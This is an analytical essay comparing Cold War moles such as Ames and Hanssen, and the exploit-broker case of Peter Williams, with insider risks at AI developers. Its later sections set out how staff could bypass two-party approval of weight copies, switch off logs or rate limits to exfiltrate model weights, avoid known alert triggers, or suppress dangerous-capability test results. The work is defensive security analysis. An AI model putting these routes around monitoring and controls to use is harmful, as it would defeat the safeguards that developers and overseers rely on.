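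Later, at the State Department, Hanssen tried to install password-breaking software on his FBI computer. This time the FBI's computer specialists discovered the attempt, documented it and referred it to the official in charge of security programmes. Hanssen said he had wanted to connect a colour printer. The excuse had some basis, since adding a printer to an office computer can require an administrator's password, but he could have asked for it. He suffered no consequences, and nobody noted the incident in his personnel or security file.

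Neither of Hanssen's posts involved testing the FBI's computers. His excuses were easy to believe because he was known for technical skill, which was rare at the bureau. Such a reputation can explain odd behaviour as well as a job title can, and many people at a company full of programmers have one.

### What an alert is worth

Even a careful investigator will accept most innocent explanations, because most odd behaviour is innocent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to measure how much a job can excuse. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 employees is a spy, and that an alert for unusual file access fires for half of all spies. If it also fires for 1% of loyal ordinary staff, the chance that a person who sets it off is a spy is

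(0.0005 × 0.5) ÷ (0.0005 × 0.5 + 0.9995 × 0.01) = 2.4%

Loyal security staff open unusual files as part of their work. If the alert fires for 25% of these staff, 0.25 replaces 0.01 in the formula, and the answer drops to 0.1%.

The same results are easier to picture as head counts. Each row of this table starts with 20,000 employees, ten of them spies:

| Situation | Spies flagged | Loyal staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
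|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff; alert fires for 1% of the loyal | 5 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Security staff; alert fires for 25% of the loyal | 5 | 4,998 | 0.1% |
| The same security staff, after somebody checks every excuse | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| An alert that fires for only 0.1% of the loyal | 5 | 20 | 20% |

About one in 41 ordinary staff flagged by an alert is a spy, compared with about one in 1,000 flagged security staff. A manager who dismisses every alert about security staff will therefore be right about 999 times in 1,000, and a spy in the security function can benefit from this even if nobody is lazy or stupid.

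The alert is even less useful if spies know what triggers it. Suppose that only 10% of spies in the security function trigger it, because the rest avoid doing so, but 25% of their loyal colleagues still do. Somebody who triggers it then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 2,000 for somebody picked at random, so an investigator would do better to look at the people who never trigger it.

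The third row of the table assumes that somebody checks each explanation with a person who would know, and that this clears 99% of the loyal staff but none of the spies. That is optimistic, since a good spy prepares his story. But the FBI came close to such a check when it asked for Ames's missing reports, and it only had to insist on an answer to complete it.

Weak alerts can also add up to strong evidence. Each alert about a member of the security staff roughly doubles the odds that the person is a spy, while an alert about an ordinary employee multiplies them by 50. About six independent alerts of the weaker kind would therefore provide as much evidence as one of the stronger. Ames's colleagues in Rome could have reported several. They noticed his missing reports, his lavish spending and his questions about cases unrelated to his job, but nobody collected these observations in his file.

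Hardly any duty would explain the behaviour in the last row. A loyal agent might search for his own name out of curiosity, but he would have almost no reason to type in the location of a Russian drop site. Hanssen's job gave him no excuse for the most incriminating thing he did on a computer, and he got away with it because nobody looked.

### Weak security as a simpler explanation

The inspector general rejected the explanation that Hanssen escaped detection for more than 20 years because he was a "master spy". The review listed six reckless acts, including the searches for himself. During his first period of spying, he set up an FBI camera on a site he was using for exchanges with the GRU. In 1986 he used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with the KGB. He deposited much of the KGB's cash in a savings account in his own name, and in 1991 he suggested that his handlers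 recruit his best friend, Jack Hoschouer. In 1993 he approached a GRU officer in a garage and told him that he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB. The Russians apparently took this for an American provocation and protested to the US government. The FBI investigated but failed to identify him.

Someone relying on expert knowledge of the checks would not have behaved like this. The inspector general accepted that Hanssen exploited his knowledge of the FBI's counterintelligence practices and its poor security. But the main thing Hanssen knew was that the security was poor, and a colleague who had only guessed this could have removed the same documents and run the same searches.

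The length of these careers also suggests that the checks were weak. If the FBI or the CIA had run even one check that caught 30% of spies each year, a spy would have had a 12% chance of lasting six years, as Hanssen did in his longest period of spying, and a 4% chance of lasting nine, as Ames did. Some spies avoid detection by luck, and those are the ones who become famous, so two cases are not conclusive. Still, the real checks probably caught far fewer than 30% a year.

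There are reasons not to blame everything on weak security. The inspector general's review was of the FBI's performance, so it was always likely to find fault with the institution. The FBI's poor internal security also did not protect every spy, since another of its agents, Earl Pitts, was successfully prosecuted for spying in the 1990s. Weak supervision alone cannot explain Ames's lunches. The CIA failed to enforce its own rule on reports, but if the meetings had not been officially permitted, the FBI would have had good reason to investigate him as soon as it saw them.

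Laatsch faced stronger computer checks than either man, so his case is the best evidence for the value of knowing the checks. But the FBI got involved so early that nobody learned how long his knowledge would have protected him.

### What might have deterred them

Checks can also deter people from spying. Hanssen told his debriefers that he "would never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. He named financial disclosure, in which employees must declare their finances, as the technique that would have deterred him most. He had good reason to fear it, because his savings account was at a bank a block from FBI headquarters and he explained his spending with invented stories about family wealth and successful investments. Ames said he might not have decided to spy in April 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph test the following year.

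Both statements shift some of the blame to the men's employers, which is a reason for caution. Hanssen was also an unreliable witness. He claimed that he stopped spying in December 1991 out of guilt, but the inspector general doubted this. The Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA were starting a new hunt for moles, so he was more likely to be exposed. If the inspector general was right, Hanssen lied about his guilt but told the truth about his fear of detection. However, the approach in the garage shows that fear did not always restrain Hanssen, who called espionage an "addiction".

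Ames's statement is harder to believe. When the CIA did schedule the test, he was "tremendously worried", but he took it and then spied for almost eight more years. Checks may deter people mainly before they start spying. Ames said that after the first payment he felt he had crossed a line and could never step back.

An employee is deterred by the risk he believes he is running, and a security post can change that belief. In the example of the four checks, an ordinary employee who thinks they all work expects a 76% chance of getting caught, while a colleague who can avoid three of them expects 30%. The difference is larger when the checks exist only on paper. Montes feared that the DIA could trace her searches, and that fear would have restrained her even if nobody read the logs, but it would not restrain an employee who knew that nobody did. Real checks can restrain even the people who run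 them. Laatsch knew enough about the DIA's monitoring that he copied documents by hand, spending most of an hour on each.

Hanssen himself suggested financial disclosure, but it would have done little against Laatsch, who told the FBI's agent he did not need money, or against Montes, who said she would have refused money.

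## Watching and steering the investigation

Nathan Laatsch expected to notice if the DIA opened a case on him. Seeing into an investigation helps a spy most once his employer knows it is losing secrets and is looking for the cause. Ames and Hanssen both worked near such searches, and in 2024 Peter Williams, a company executive, supervised one. How much this helped them depends partly on how investigators look for a mole.

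### Who knew each lost secret

A mole hunt usually starts from the losses. Investigators list everyone who knew about one lost source, do the same for the next, and keep the names that appear on every list.

Suppose an agency has 500 ordinary officers, each with a one in five chance of having known about any given case, and ten reviewers who knew about all of them. One of the reviewers is the mole. On average, the comparison leaves these names:

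| Lost cases compared | Ordinary officers left | Reviewers left | Reviewers' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 10 | 93% |

Three comparisons cut 510 names to 14. After that the method stops narrowing the list, because investigators cannot use further losses to tell apart people who knew everything. They would be right to suspect the reviewers as a group, but would have only a 1 in 10 chance of picking the guilty one.

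The method also needs good records. If a mole knew about six lost cases but the list for each case had a 10% chance of leaving him out, he would appear on all six only 53% of the time. The method can fail too if a second spy betrayed some of the cases, because the mole may not have known about those. In mid-1988 the CIA counted 16 recruited sources it had lost in 1985 and 1986. Edward Lee Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, so investigators could confidently attribute only six to someone else.

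The CIA was slow to use the method fully. In October 1986 it set up a Special Task Force of four people, two of them retired officers, to find out what the lost cases had in common. The group asked which offices and employees had known about them, but according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence it never drew up a formal list of suspects. It also did not study the surviving cases thoroughly, although a case's survival is weak evidence that the people who knew about it were not spies.

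In the summer of 1991, a joint unit of CIA and FBI officers started the investigation again, and by August it had counted 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases. It chose 29 of them for priority attention, and its members admitted that they relied more on judgment than on a systematic method. The CIA members knew many of the employees and picked those who had problems or gave them a bad feeling, while the FBI members mostly went by access. Ames was on every member's list, but some members were more suspicious of other people.

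The unit's final report, in March 1993, correctly concluded that the KGB had a mole who had worked at CIA headquarters in 1985 and could betray almost all Soviet operations. An appendix listed about 40 people with access, including Ames. If everyone on the list was equally likely to be the mole, 20 months of work had raised the chance for each of them from 1 in 198 to about 1 in 40.

By then the unit knew far more about Ames than it put in the report. A colleague had told the CIA in November 1989 that he was living beyond his means, and in the spring of 1992 the unit began a full check of his finances, which it did for nobody else among the 29. Credit card companies reported charges of $20,000 to $30,000 a month. Bank records showed about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits that his salary could not explain. Many of the deposits matched his meetings with Chuvakhin.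 Ames had used those lunches as an excuse in 1985, and the paperwork on them now helped the unit work out when the KGB had paid him.

By October 1992 the unit was fairly certain that Ames was the mole. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General later criticised the unit's report for presenting him simply as one of 40 CIA employees with access. The FBI opened an intensive investigation of him in 1993, after the unit briefed it. But the lists alone would not have identified him.

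The FBI could not even draw up such a list, because it had kept poor track of documents and its staff had often ignored need to know. In late 1986 it learned that the KGB had arrested Motorin and Martynov, the bureau's two most important Soviet sources, and it formed a task force of six to find out why. The task force could not establish who had had access to the two cases, so it investigated none of the FBI employees who knew about them. In September 1987 it reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, but without the list it would probably have found no evidence even if there was a spy.

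Another FBI study, completed in November 1988, examined more than 50 operations that had gone wrong since 1986 and suggested that a mole in the CIA was the more likely cause. Hanssen had betrayed most of the important operations. Poor records protected him, as they would have protected any other FBI employee. Ames also unknowingly protected him, because both men had named Motorin and Martynov. Even a perfect search at the CIA would have found a real traitor who seemed to explain their arrests.

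### Ames and the defector

Investigators can ask someone from the other side who the mole is, rather than compare lists. Ames had tried to prevent this by betraying the KGB officers best placed to report him. But on 1 August 1985 Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel, defected to the United States, and the CIA chose Ames as one of three officers to question him.

Ames questioned Yurchenko 20 times in August and September, sometimes alone, and told the KGB everything the defector revealed. There is no sign that Yurchenko knew anything that pointed to Ames, but if he had, Ames might have been the first to hear it and could have tried to keep it out of the record.

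Yurchenko did have a clue to a different spy. He had seen 1984 KGB cables about a former CIA employee called "Robert", whom the CIA soon identified as Howard. While Yurchenko was talking in Washington, the KGB met Howard in Vienna and warned him that an officer who knew about his case was missing. The KGB could tell without Ames's help that one of its colonels had disappeared. FBI agents confronted Howard in September, and two days later he evaded their surveillance and fled the country. Yurchenko changed his mind and returned to Moscow that November. The Senate committee found no evidence that Ames played a direct part in his return.

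After Howard was exposed as a traitor, the CIA could blame him for some of its losses, but by the end of 1985 its Soviet division had realised that he could not account for all of them.

### False trails

From October 1985 the KGB tried to make the CIA and FBI believe that their lost sources were safe, or that it had caught them without help from a mole. It spread word among its own staff that Howard was mainly to blame for the losses. It had one prisoner contact someone in the United States as if nothing were wrong. Soviet officials also hinted to CIA officers that carelessness or personal failings at the agency had caused some of the losses.

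Ames made some of these tricks possible. He had told the KGB which Soviets were working for the CIA, so it could feed them false explanations for earlier arrests and let them pass these on to the agency. The KGB then arrested these sources too. In June 1988 it tried its most elaborate trick, having one of its own officers tell the CIA that five of the losses were due to mistakes by the sources or their handlers. CIA officers disagreed about whether to believe him, and the agency spent much time over the next two years analysing his claims.

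False explanations weaken the comparison of lists, because investigators leave out every loss that they blame on Howard or on a careless meeting. In the example above, omitting two of the four losses would leave 30 names instead of 11.

The tricks could also have revealed that the KGB had a mole, since it had little reason to invent excuses for the arrests unless it was protecting somebody. CIA officers began to recognise a pattern in late 1986, but the Senate committee found no sign that seeing through a trick brought them any closer to that conclusion.

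Other false trails had nothing to do with Ames or the KGB's tricks. In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard, confessed that he had had a relationship with the KGB while serving at the American embassy in Moscow. A fellow guard said that Lonetree had let the KGB into the building, where it might have read the CIA's files. The second guard withdrew this statement, but the Special Task Force spent months on the theory before most of its members gave it up in August 1987. In September Ames, who was then in Rome, speculated in a message to the KGB that the Lonetree case would divert attention from him.

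In August 1990 a defector described a CIA officer whom the KGB had supposedly recruited in the 1970s. Investigators spent more than a year on the lead before deciding it was unreliable. In October 1991 the joint unit set aside its own plan and pursued a report of another mole. A CIA officer had probably made up the report to advance his career or earn money.

### Ames's jobs during the hunt

Ames returned from Rome in July 1989. Over the next two and a half years the CIA moved him through several posts, one of them in the centre that housed the hunt:

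| Period | Ames's post | State of the hunt |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 1989 | Head of the Soviet division's Western Europe branch | A colleague reports his new wealth |
| December 1989 to August 1990 | Head of the division's Czechoslovakia branch | The check on his finances stalls |
| October 1990 to August 1991 | Analysis Group, Counterintelligence Center | Investigators arrange a background check and polygraph test; the joint unit starts work |
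| September to December 1991 | Head of a KGB working group in the Soviet division | The joint unit interviews him |
| December 1991 to February 1994 | Counternarcotics Center | The unit obtains his bank records; the FBI takes over |

The CIA had created the Counterintelligence Center in 1988 and moved the Special Task Force into its Security Group. Ames worked in the same centre, in the Analysis Group, and could see data that identified almost every double agent operation the United States controlled. His managers had heard of the doubts about him, but they were short of an officer from the Directorate of Operations, and the head of the Analysis Group considered the posting "manageable".

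The Senate committee's account contains no evidence that Ames saw the investigators' files. On 9 March 1993, the month the FBI assembled a team to investigate him, he told the KGB that he had no indication that anybody suspected him. Working in the same centre as the investigators had not given him a reliable view of their work.

Ames did try to get closer to the investigation. Soon after Rome, he offered to set up a group that would review all of the CIA's Soviet cases for counterintelligence purposes. This would have let him investigate his own crimes, but nothing seems to have come of it. When the joint unit interviewed him on 12 November 1991, he twice volunteered that he had once left his safe unlocked. He said it had contained case histories and the combinations to other safes. Apparently he wanted to suggest another way the KGB could have learned about the lost cases, but the remark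 seems to have made the unit more suspicious of him.

The fear that a mole might be watching slowed the hunt more than anything Ames is known to have seen. CIA managers preferred a small team because a mole was less likely to hear about it, and for years a single investigator followed up the leads. In January 1990 he left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the check on Ames's finances.

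That autumn the investigators decided Ames should take a polygraph test, but waited for his next routine one, due in 1991, so as not to alert him. For the same reason, they did not ask the examiners to question him about particular purchases. On the first day, Ames showed signs of deception when asked about foreign contacts. Four days later he passed with a different examiner, and the investigators became less suspicious. Ames had prepared for questions about his money by getting a notarised letter that described his house as a gift from his mother-in-law, but he said nobody ever asked where the money for it came from.

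### Hanssen finds the search for himself

Hanssen saw more of the FBI's investigations than Ames saw of the CIA's. During his second period of spying, he gave the KGB an FBI study of possible Soviet moles or other secret Soviet access. He also betrayed the investigation of Felix Bloch, a senior State Department official whom the FBI suspected of helping the KGB. In 1993, after he approached the GRU officer in a garage, he used the FBI's computer system to follow its inquiry into the incident.

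In the spring of 1999, while searching the Automated Case Support system, Hanssen came across the FBI's most important Russian espionage case. The FBI was looking for a mole who had done exceptional damage. Hanssen was that mole, but the FBI had settled on a CIA officer, whom it later exonerated. Within a day Hanssen had learned the officer's name. The FBI had meant to keep the case documents out of the system, but employees had uploaded some by mistake.

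Hanssen's searches for his own name could not have alerted him to this case while its documents named somebody else. Finding the case was more useful, because it showed him that the FBI was looking in the wrong agency. It also helped draw him back into spying after a break of more than seven years. He said that he wanted to "save" the CIA officer by warning the KGB, and that the case offered the excitement he craved. The Justice Department's inspector general accepted the discovery and his debts as the two reasons for his return. He contacted the Russians again in July 1999 and later sent them the names of several people whom the FBI was investigating for espionage.

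Hanssen does not seem to have steered the search, because the FBI had chosen the wrong suspect before he found the file. In late 2000 the FBI obtained information that identified Hanssen as the spy, and it then offered him a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him more closely. He took the job in January 2001 and was still spying five weeks later, when he left a package for his handlers on the day of his arrest.

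### What a colleague told Hanssen about Montes

Hanssen also learned about an investigation without searching for it. When the FBI began an intelligence case that might upset a foreign government, it usually told the State Department's Office of Foreign Missions, where Hanssen had an undemanding job as the FBI's representative. In late 2000, Terry Holstad, head of the Cuba unit at FBI headquarters, therefore told him about the secret investigation of Montes, according to a Stars and Stripes report that drew on a book by the journalist Jim Popkin.

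Holstad could not remember whether he had used Montes's name. He had given enough detail that Hanssen could have alerted Moscow, and Moscow could have told Havana. After Hanssen's arrest in February 2001, Holstad spent months worrying that Montes would flee. He later interviewed Hanssen in prison as part of a team assessing the damage. Hanssen denied having passed on the information and said he was interested only in Russia. Holstad did not believe him, because he thought Hanssen would have told the Russians anything that made him look important.

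Montes's behaviour suggests that no warning reached her. FBI agents filmed her making calls from pay phones while she had a mobile phone in her handbag, and she was still working at the DIA when they arrested her that September. But Moscow may have known about the case and kept quiet, so this does not settle whether Hanssen told the truth.

### Peter Williams

Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, looks for unknown flaws in software and writes exploits, programs that use such flaws to break into phones and computers. It sells the exploits to the United States and allied governments. Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before joining one of the firms that became Trenchant. In April 2022 he used the name John Taylor to offer one of Trenchant's exploits to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the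 Russian government.

According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, Williams agreed to sell eight exploits or parts of exploits over three years. The contracts promised him more than $4 million, and he collected about $1.3 million. He told the court that he had had financial difficulties and that depression and burnout had impaired his judgment, though he accepted that they had not caused his crimes. Prosecutors replied that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant in the same period and wanted a more luxurious life.

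Williams became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024. That same month, the company learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. It assigned someone to investigate under Williams's supervision. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant gave this result to the FBI in November.

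Williams himself had copied the code from that network to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or Trenchant. The person investigating the leak reported to him. His "super user" rights also let him see all the activity, logs and data on the network, including records that might have exposed him.

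In February 2025 Trenchant invited one of its developers to London for what he thought was a team-building event. There, Williams told him by video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. Trenchant took his devices and later dismissed him. Colleagues told him that the company suspected him of leaking exploits for Google's Chrome browser. TechCrunch's *Apple alerts exploit developer that his iPhone was targeted with government spyware* reports that he and three former colleagues said he had no access to the Chrome tools. He worked on iPhones, and Trenchant let its teams see only the tools for their own platform.

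If they are right, a simple access list would have cleared the developer, while Williams would have appeared on the list for every stolen tool. Uren (2025) noted in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that Williams both ran the leak inquiry and fired the developer. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for his conduct.

It is less certain that he framed anyone. The court documents do not show whether he tried to blame the thefts on the developer, and it is not publicly known whether the stolen tools included Chrome exploits. The "former employee" in the November findings was probably somebody else, since the developer still worked at Trenchant then. But Williams could protect himself without planting evidence, by accepting a weak conclusion and keeping quiet.

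The FBI had meanwhile begun its own investigation, which Williams did not control. He knew about it and still signed a contract in June 2025 to sell an eighth item for $500,000. He sent the code to the Russian broker days before agents interviewed him on 2 July. When asked how somebody could have stolen the tools without setting off an alarm, he said an insider could have copied them from the secure network to a phone or an external drive. He later admitted that he had stolen them this way.

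On 6 August the agents interviewed him again. About an hour in, they confronted him with receipts for cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. Supervising Trenchant's inquiry had not shown him what the FBI was collecting, and it may have made him overconfident.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 the court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted costing the company $35 million. Prosecutors sought that amount in restitution, but the judge later set restitution at $10 million, Zero Day reported.

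### Reluctance to suspect colleagues

Williams had direct authority over the inquiry into his own crimes, but the CIA and FBI themselves caused much of what went wrong in their investigations. From October 1986 to July 1989, when Ames was in Rome and could not watch the investigators, the CIA's hunt produced no suspect list. It made its first real progress in 1991, when he was working in the centre that housed it. The comparison is imperfect because the KGB used his information to lay false trails throughout, but it is hard to blame the hunt's slow progress on his later closeness to it.

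Before the hunt began, a presidential advisory board reviewed the Howard case and found that the CIA's Soviet division could not "think the unthinkable" and consider that one of the directorate's own officers might be a spy. In June 1986 the CIA's director, William Casey, told the head of the directorate that he was appalled by this unwillingness. According to the Senate committee, his rebuke had little apparent effect on the search for the cause of the losses.

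The investigators also hesitated to bring in the CIA's own financial experts, and were even warier of outsiders such as the FBI, because they thought people outside the directorate would not understand its culture. In the background check of April 1991, one co-worker said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. When asked to explain it, he took the remark back because Ames did not fit the profile. The security officer who assessed the check decided it had no counterintelligence implications.

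The FBI was at least as reluctant to investigate its own employees. The joint unit's 1993 report listed CIA employees with access but had no comparable list for the FBI. In the years of searching for the mole who proved to be Hanssen, the bureau never opened even a preliminary inquiry into anyone who worked there, even though it had information suggesting that the mole might be an FBI employee and believed that he had betrayed some FBI operations.

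The FBI also missed a direct lead. In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law Mark Wauck, himself an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor in Chicago. The supervisor dismissed the report, and no rule required him to pass it on. The two men later disagreed about what Wauck had said, but the Justice Department's inspector general believed it was enough to justify following up.

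Some caution about accusing colleagues was reasonable. In 1988 the CIA investigated another employee of the Soviet division who knew about some of the lost cases and was spending far more than his salary. After a year, the CIA's only investigator on the lost cases established that the employee's spouse had inherited the money. The CIA still removed the employee from sensitive operations, although the inquiry had found no link to the losses. The same investigator then took on Ames, who also claimed to have married into money. The investigator may have found this easier to believe because a similar story had just proved true. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family of Ames's wife, Rosario, was well connected and financially stable. That autumn the investigators put the inquiry into Ames on hold.

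The KGB's false trails worked partly because of this reluctance. Careless meetings, Howard and a break-in at the embassy were all explanations that let CIA officers keep trusting their colleagues. Trenchant trusted its general manager, Williams, in much the same way, but it also gave him power over the investigation. That mistake protected him until the FBI investigated without him.

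## Which staff at an AI developer hold comparable positions

As Trenchant's general manager, Peter Williams could read his company's secrets, see the logs of its secure network and supervise the search for the leak. Few people at a large AI developer are likely to have all these powers. Some employees can read or copy the model weights. Others control permissions and audit logs, so they decide who can access the weights and what record of that access remains. Still others run the tests and monitors that managers use to judge whether a model is safe. Staff who test a model for dangerous abilities can do much of their work by sending it questions, without opening the weights file.

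### What each role could read, change and hide

This table lists plausible powers, and companies divide the work differently. A careful developer would not give one person all the powers listed in any one row.

| Role | Could read | Could change | Could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | Designs of the defences, lists of known flaws | Access rules and the code that enforces them | A flaw they have found |
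| Infrastructure administrators | Much of what is on the machines they run | Permissions, storage, log settings | Their own activity, if they also control the logs |
| Evaluation and monitoring staff | Test questions, raw results, alert rules | Which tests run and what counts as a failure | A dangerous ability or a genuine alert |
| Insider-risk investigators | Colleagues' computer activity and vetting files | Whom to watch and which cases to close | Evidence against themselves or an accomplice |
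| Outside contractors | Whatever the contract covers, sometimes including code | Usually little, unless they run a system | Findings they leave out of their report |
| Researchers (for comparison) | Training methods, experiments, sometimes weights | Training code and data | A change to a model in training |

Security engineers build and maintain the defences, so they know where these are weak. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. It recommended that a developer that wants to withstand disloyal employees keep a register of known security risks and have a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. At a company of 5,000, that would mean 250 people. Most of them would not need the whole register, but anyone who read it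 would learn the company's known weak points. An engineer who found a new flaw could also leave it off the register and use it later.

Infrastructure administrators maintain servers, storage and accounts. They often have privileged access, meaning they can change systems, permissions or logs that ordinary users can't. Hanssen had to break into his colleagues' hard drives to read them, but an administrator may be able to open colleagues' drives as part of the job.

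Insider-risk investigators, like the DIA team Nathan Laatsch worked in, look for employees who may be stealing or leaking. They may have no access to the weights, but they can learn which colleagues are under suspicion. They may also learn which employees are vulnerable if the developer follows RAND's recommendation to screen everyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems extensively every six months. The screening results would interest a foreign recruiter for the same reason as the vetting files at Germany's BND.

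### Who can reach the weights

RAND suggested limits on access to model weights for developers that want protection against insiders and organised criminals. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights, through a system that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work on the weights directly, on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Up to 20 could make copies. Depending on how much the groups overlap, the limits allow for 100 to 170 people in total.

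These figures are recommendations, and the experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

Limiting how much data each person can take out reduces the danger of giving a larger group access. In RAND's example, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, so a lone researcher would need 83 years to remove a model of one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. RAND warned that a compressed or partial copy might still be useful, and advised developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At one-tenth the size, one researcher would still need more than eight years. Fifty working together would need only two months, but a conspiracy that large would be hard to keep secret.

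All of this depends on the limit staying in place. Someone with access to the weights who could also remove the limit could send the whole terabyte over an ordinary gigabit connection in a little over two hours. An administrator who controls the limit may therefore pose a greater risk than any researcher subject to it.

Some researchers may have more access than RAND's limits would allow. In 2024 RAND noted that many existing workflows gave people full access to the weights, including popular software for finding faults in models and for interpretability research, which studies how models work inside. Developers may have replaced these tools since, but at that time a researcher with no security post could have had all the access needed to steal the weights.

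In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights, including two-party authorisation for access to the weights. It aimed the controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. A longer Anthropic report also described limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

Outsiders can learn from a two-party rule how many people must agree to a request, but not how many employees can make one, how many can approve it or how often anyone refuses. Without those numbers, they cannot compare Anthropic with RAND's suggested limits. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, since replaced, at least distinguished employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights from those who could not. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy requires protection against insider threats and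 recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

### Who controls permissions and logs

A list of people with access to the weights is incomplete without the people who can change the list. Suppose 20 people, RAND's suggested maximum, can copy the weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal. If any of them can do so alone, there is a 2% chance that at least one is a potential thief. If every copy needs the approval of two of the 20, a thief needs a disloyal partner, and the chance that the group contains two disloyal people is about 0.02%.

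If the developer also has ten administrators with the same chance of disloyalty, each able to switch off the approval rule and make a copy alone, the risk rises to about 1%, because one disloyal administrator is enough. That is about 50 times the risk the developer intended, even though the written rule is unchanged. RAND likewise called it critical that nobody be able to bypass such approvals, whether through a built-in override or by opening the files directly.

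The example assumes that a loyal colleague always refuses an improper request. But a busy colleague may approve one without reading it, so the rule would protect the weights less well than the 0.02% suggests.

Control over the logs is useful to a spy even without access to the weights. An administrator who stopped a log from recording could protect an accomplice who did have access. An investigator could do the same by closing the case even though the log was accurate.

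Security staff may also know about traps that other employees do not. RAND suggested placing decoys on the network, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm if anyone opens it. A decoy might catch a researcher who did not know about it, but it would not catch the people who planted it or who receive its alarms. Many of RAND's experts doubted that decoys work at all, so knowing about them may be only a small advantage.

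### What a disloyal evaluator could do

Evaluators measure what a model can do, and monitoring staff watch how people and other software use it. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so its suggested limits do not cover employees who could falsify a test.

Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards if a new model can give substantial help with building a biological weapon. An evaluator who reported a high score as a low one could persuade managers to release the model without those safeguards. Every customer would then have access to the dangerous ability, whereas stolen weights would at first give it only to the thief. But the developer could repeat the test and withdraw the model once it discovered the false report, while it could not recall stolen weights.

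A disloyal evaluator could also skip a test. Loyal evaluators sometimes do this when a deadline is close or equipment has failed, so a missing result would be easy to excuse. Managers might not even ask for an explanation unless someone had listed the required tests in advance.

How much an evaluator can hide depends on how much of the process they control. If five independent tests for the same dangerous ability each had a 60% chance of detecting it, together they would detect it 99% of the time. If one evaluator suppressed one test, the other four would still detect it 97% of the time. But a person who wrote the only summary that managers read could suppress all five. Suppressing even one test would do more harm if each test covered a different danger, because no other test would make up for the missing one.

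If monitoring staff told an outsider what triggers an alert, the developer would see fewer alerts. It might take this as good news and would have no obvious reason to change the monitor.

Evaluators also have a legitimate reason for behaviour that would look alarming in other employees. RAND recommended that developers detect and block questions about dangerous subjects and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Evaluators may need to send such prompts for their work, so an alert about an evaluator is weak evidence of disloyalty. Ames's stacks of old files on recruited Russians were weak evidence for the same reason, because his job could explain them.

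So far, this argument is based on what the job allows rather than on a proven case. The closest example is the intern who allegedly disrupted a model's training, but that allegation concerned training code, not a safety test.

### Outside contractors

Contractors range from cleaners to the companies that run data centres. Outside security testers, whom developers hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, are the contractors who most resemble a counterintelligence reviewer.

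RAND recommended giving these testers the system's design and code, employee credentials so that they could imitate a disloyal employee, and any other access they requested to test another part of the system. It wanted them to pay special attention to the weights and to the checks on who may use them. A good tester could therefore learn more about the defences than most of the developer's own engineers know.

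Like Ames's branch, the testers need wide access because they have to find weaknesses that people working on one part would miss. Even if their access ends with the contract, they still know what they found. That knowledge would become less useful as the developer repaired the faults they reported, but knowledge of a fault that a disloyal tester left out of the report would stay useful for longer.

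Other suppliers might have physical access to the machines without permission to read what is on them. RAND recommended that no third-party service have access to the weights, and that suppliers with access to sensitive material be as secure as the developer. The developer may still know less about a supplier's staff than about its own employees, because another company chose and vetted them. Remote IT contractors may also be impostors.

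### Researchers and training methods

Security staff at an AI developer may have the most control over permissions and logs, but they do not necessarily have the broadest access. Researchers may know far more about how the company trains its models.

The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the organisation's earlier work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the new techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. A company can keep its weights on a few protected servers, but these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. They can leak through a conversation or a screen that somebody else can see.

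Such knowledge can be very valuable. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival using methods two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power to match the leader. One employee might not be able to close that gap, since a single improvement might account for only part of it. But a researcher who followed several projects could take far more than any one team's work.

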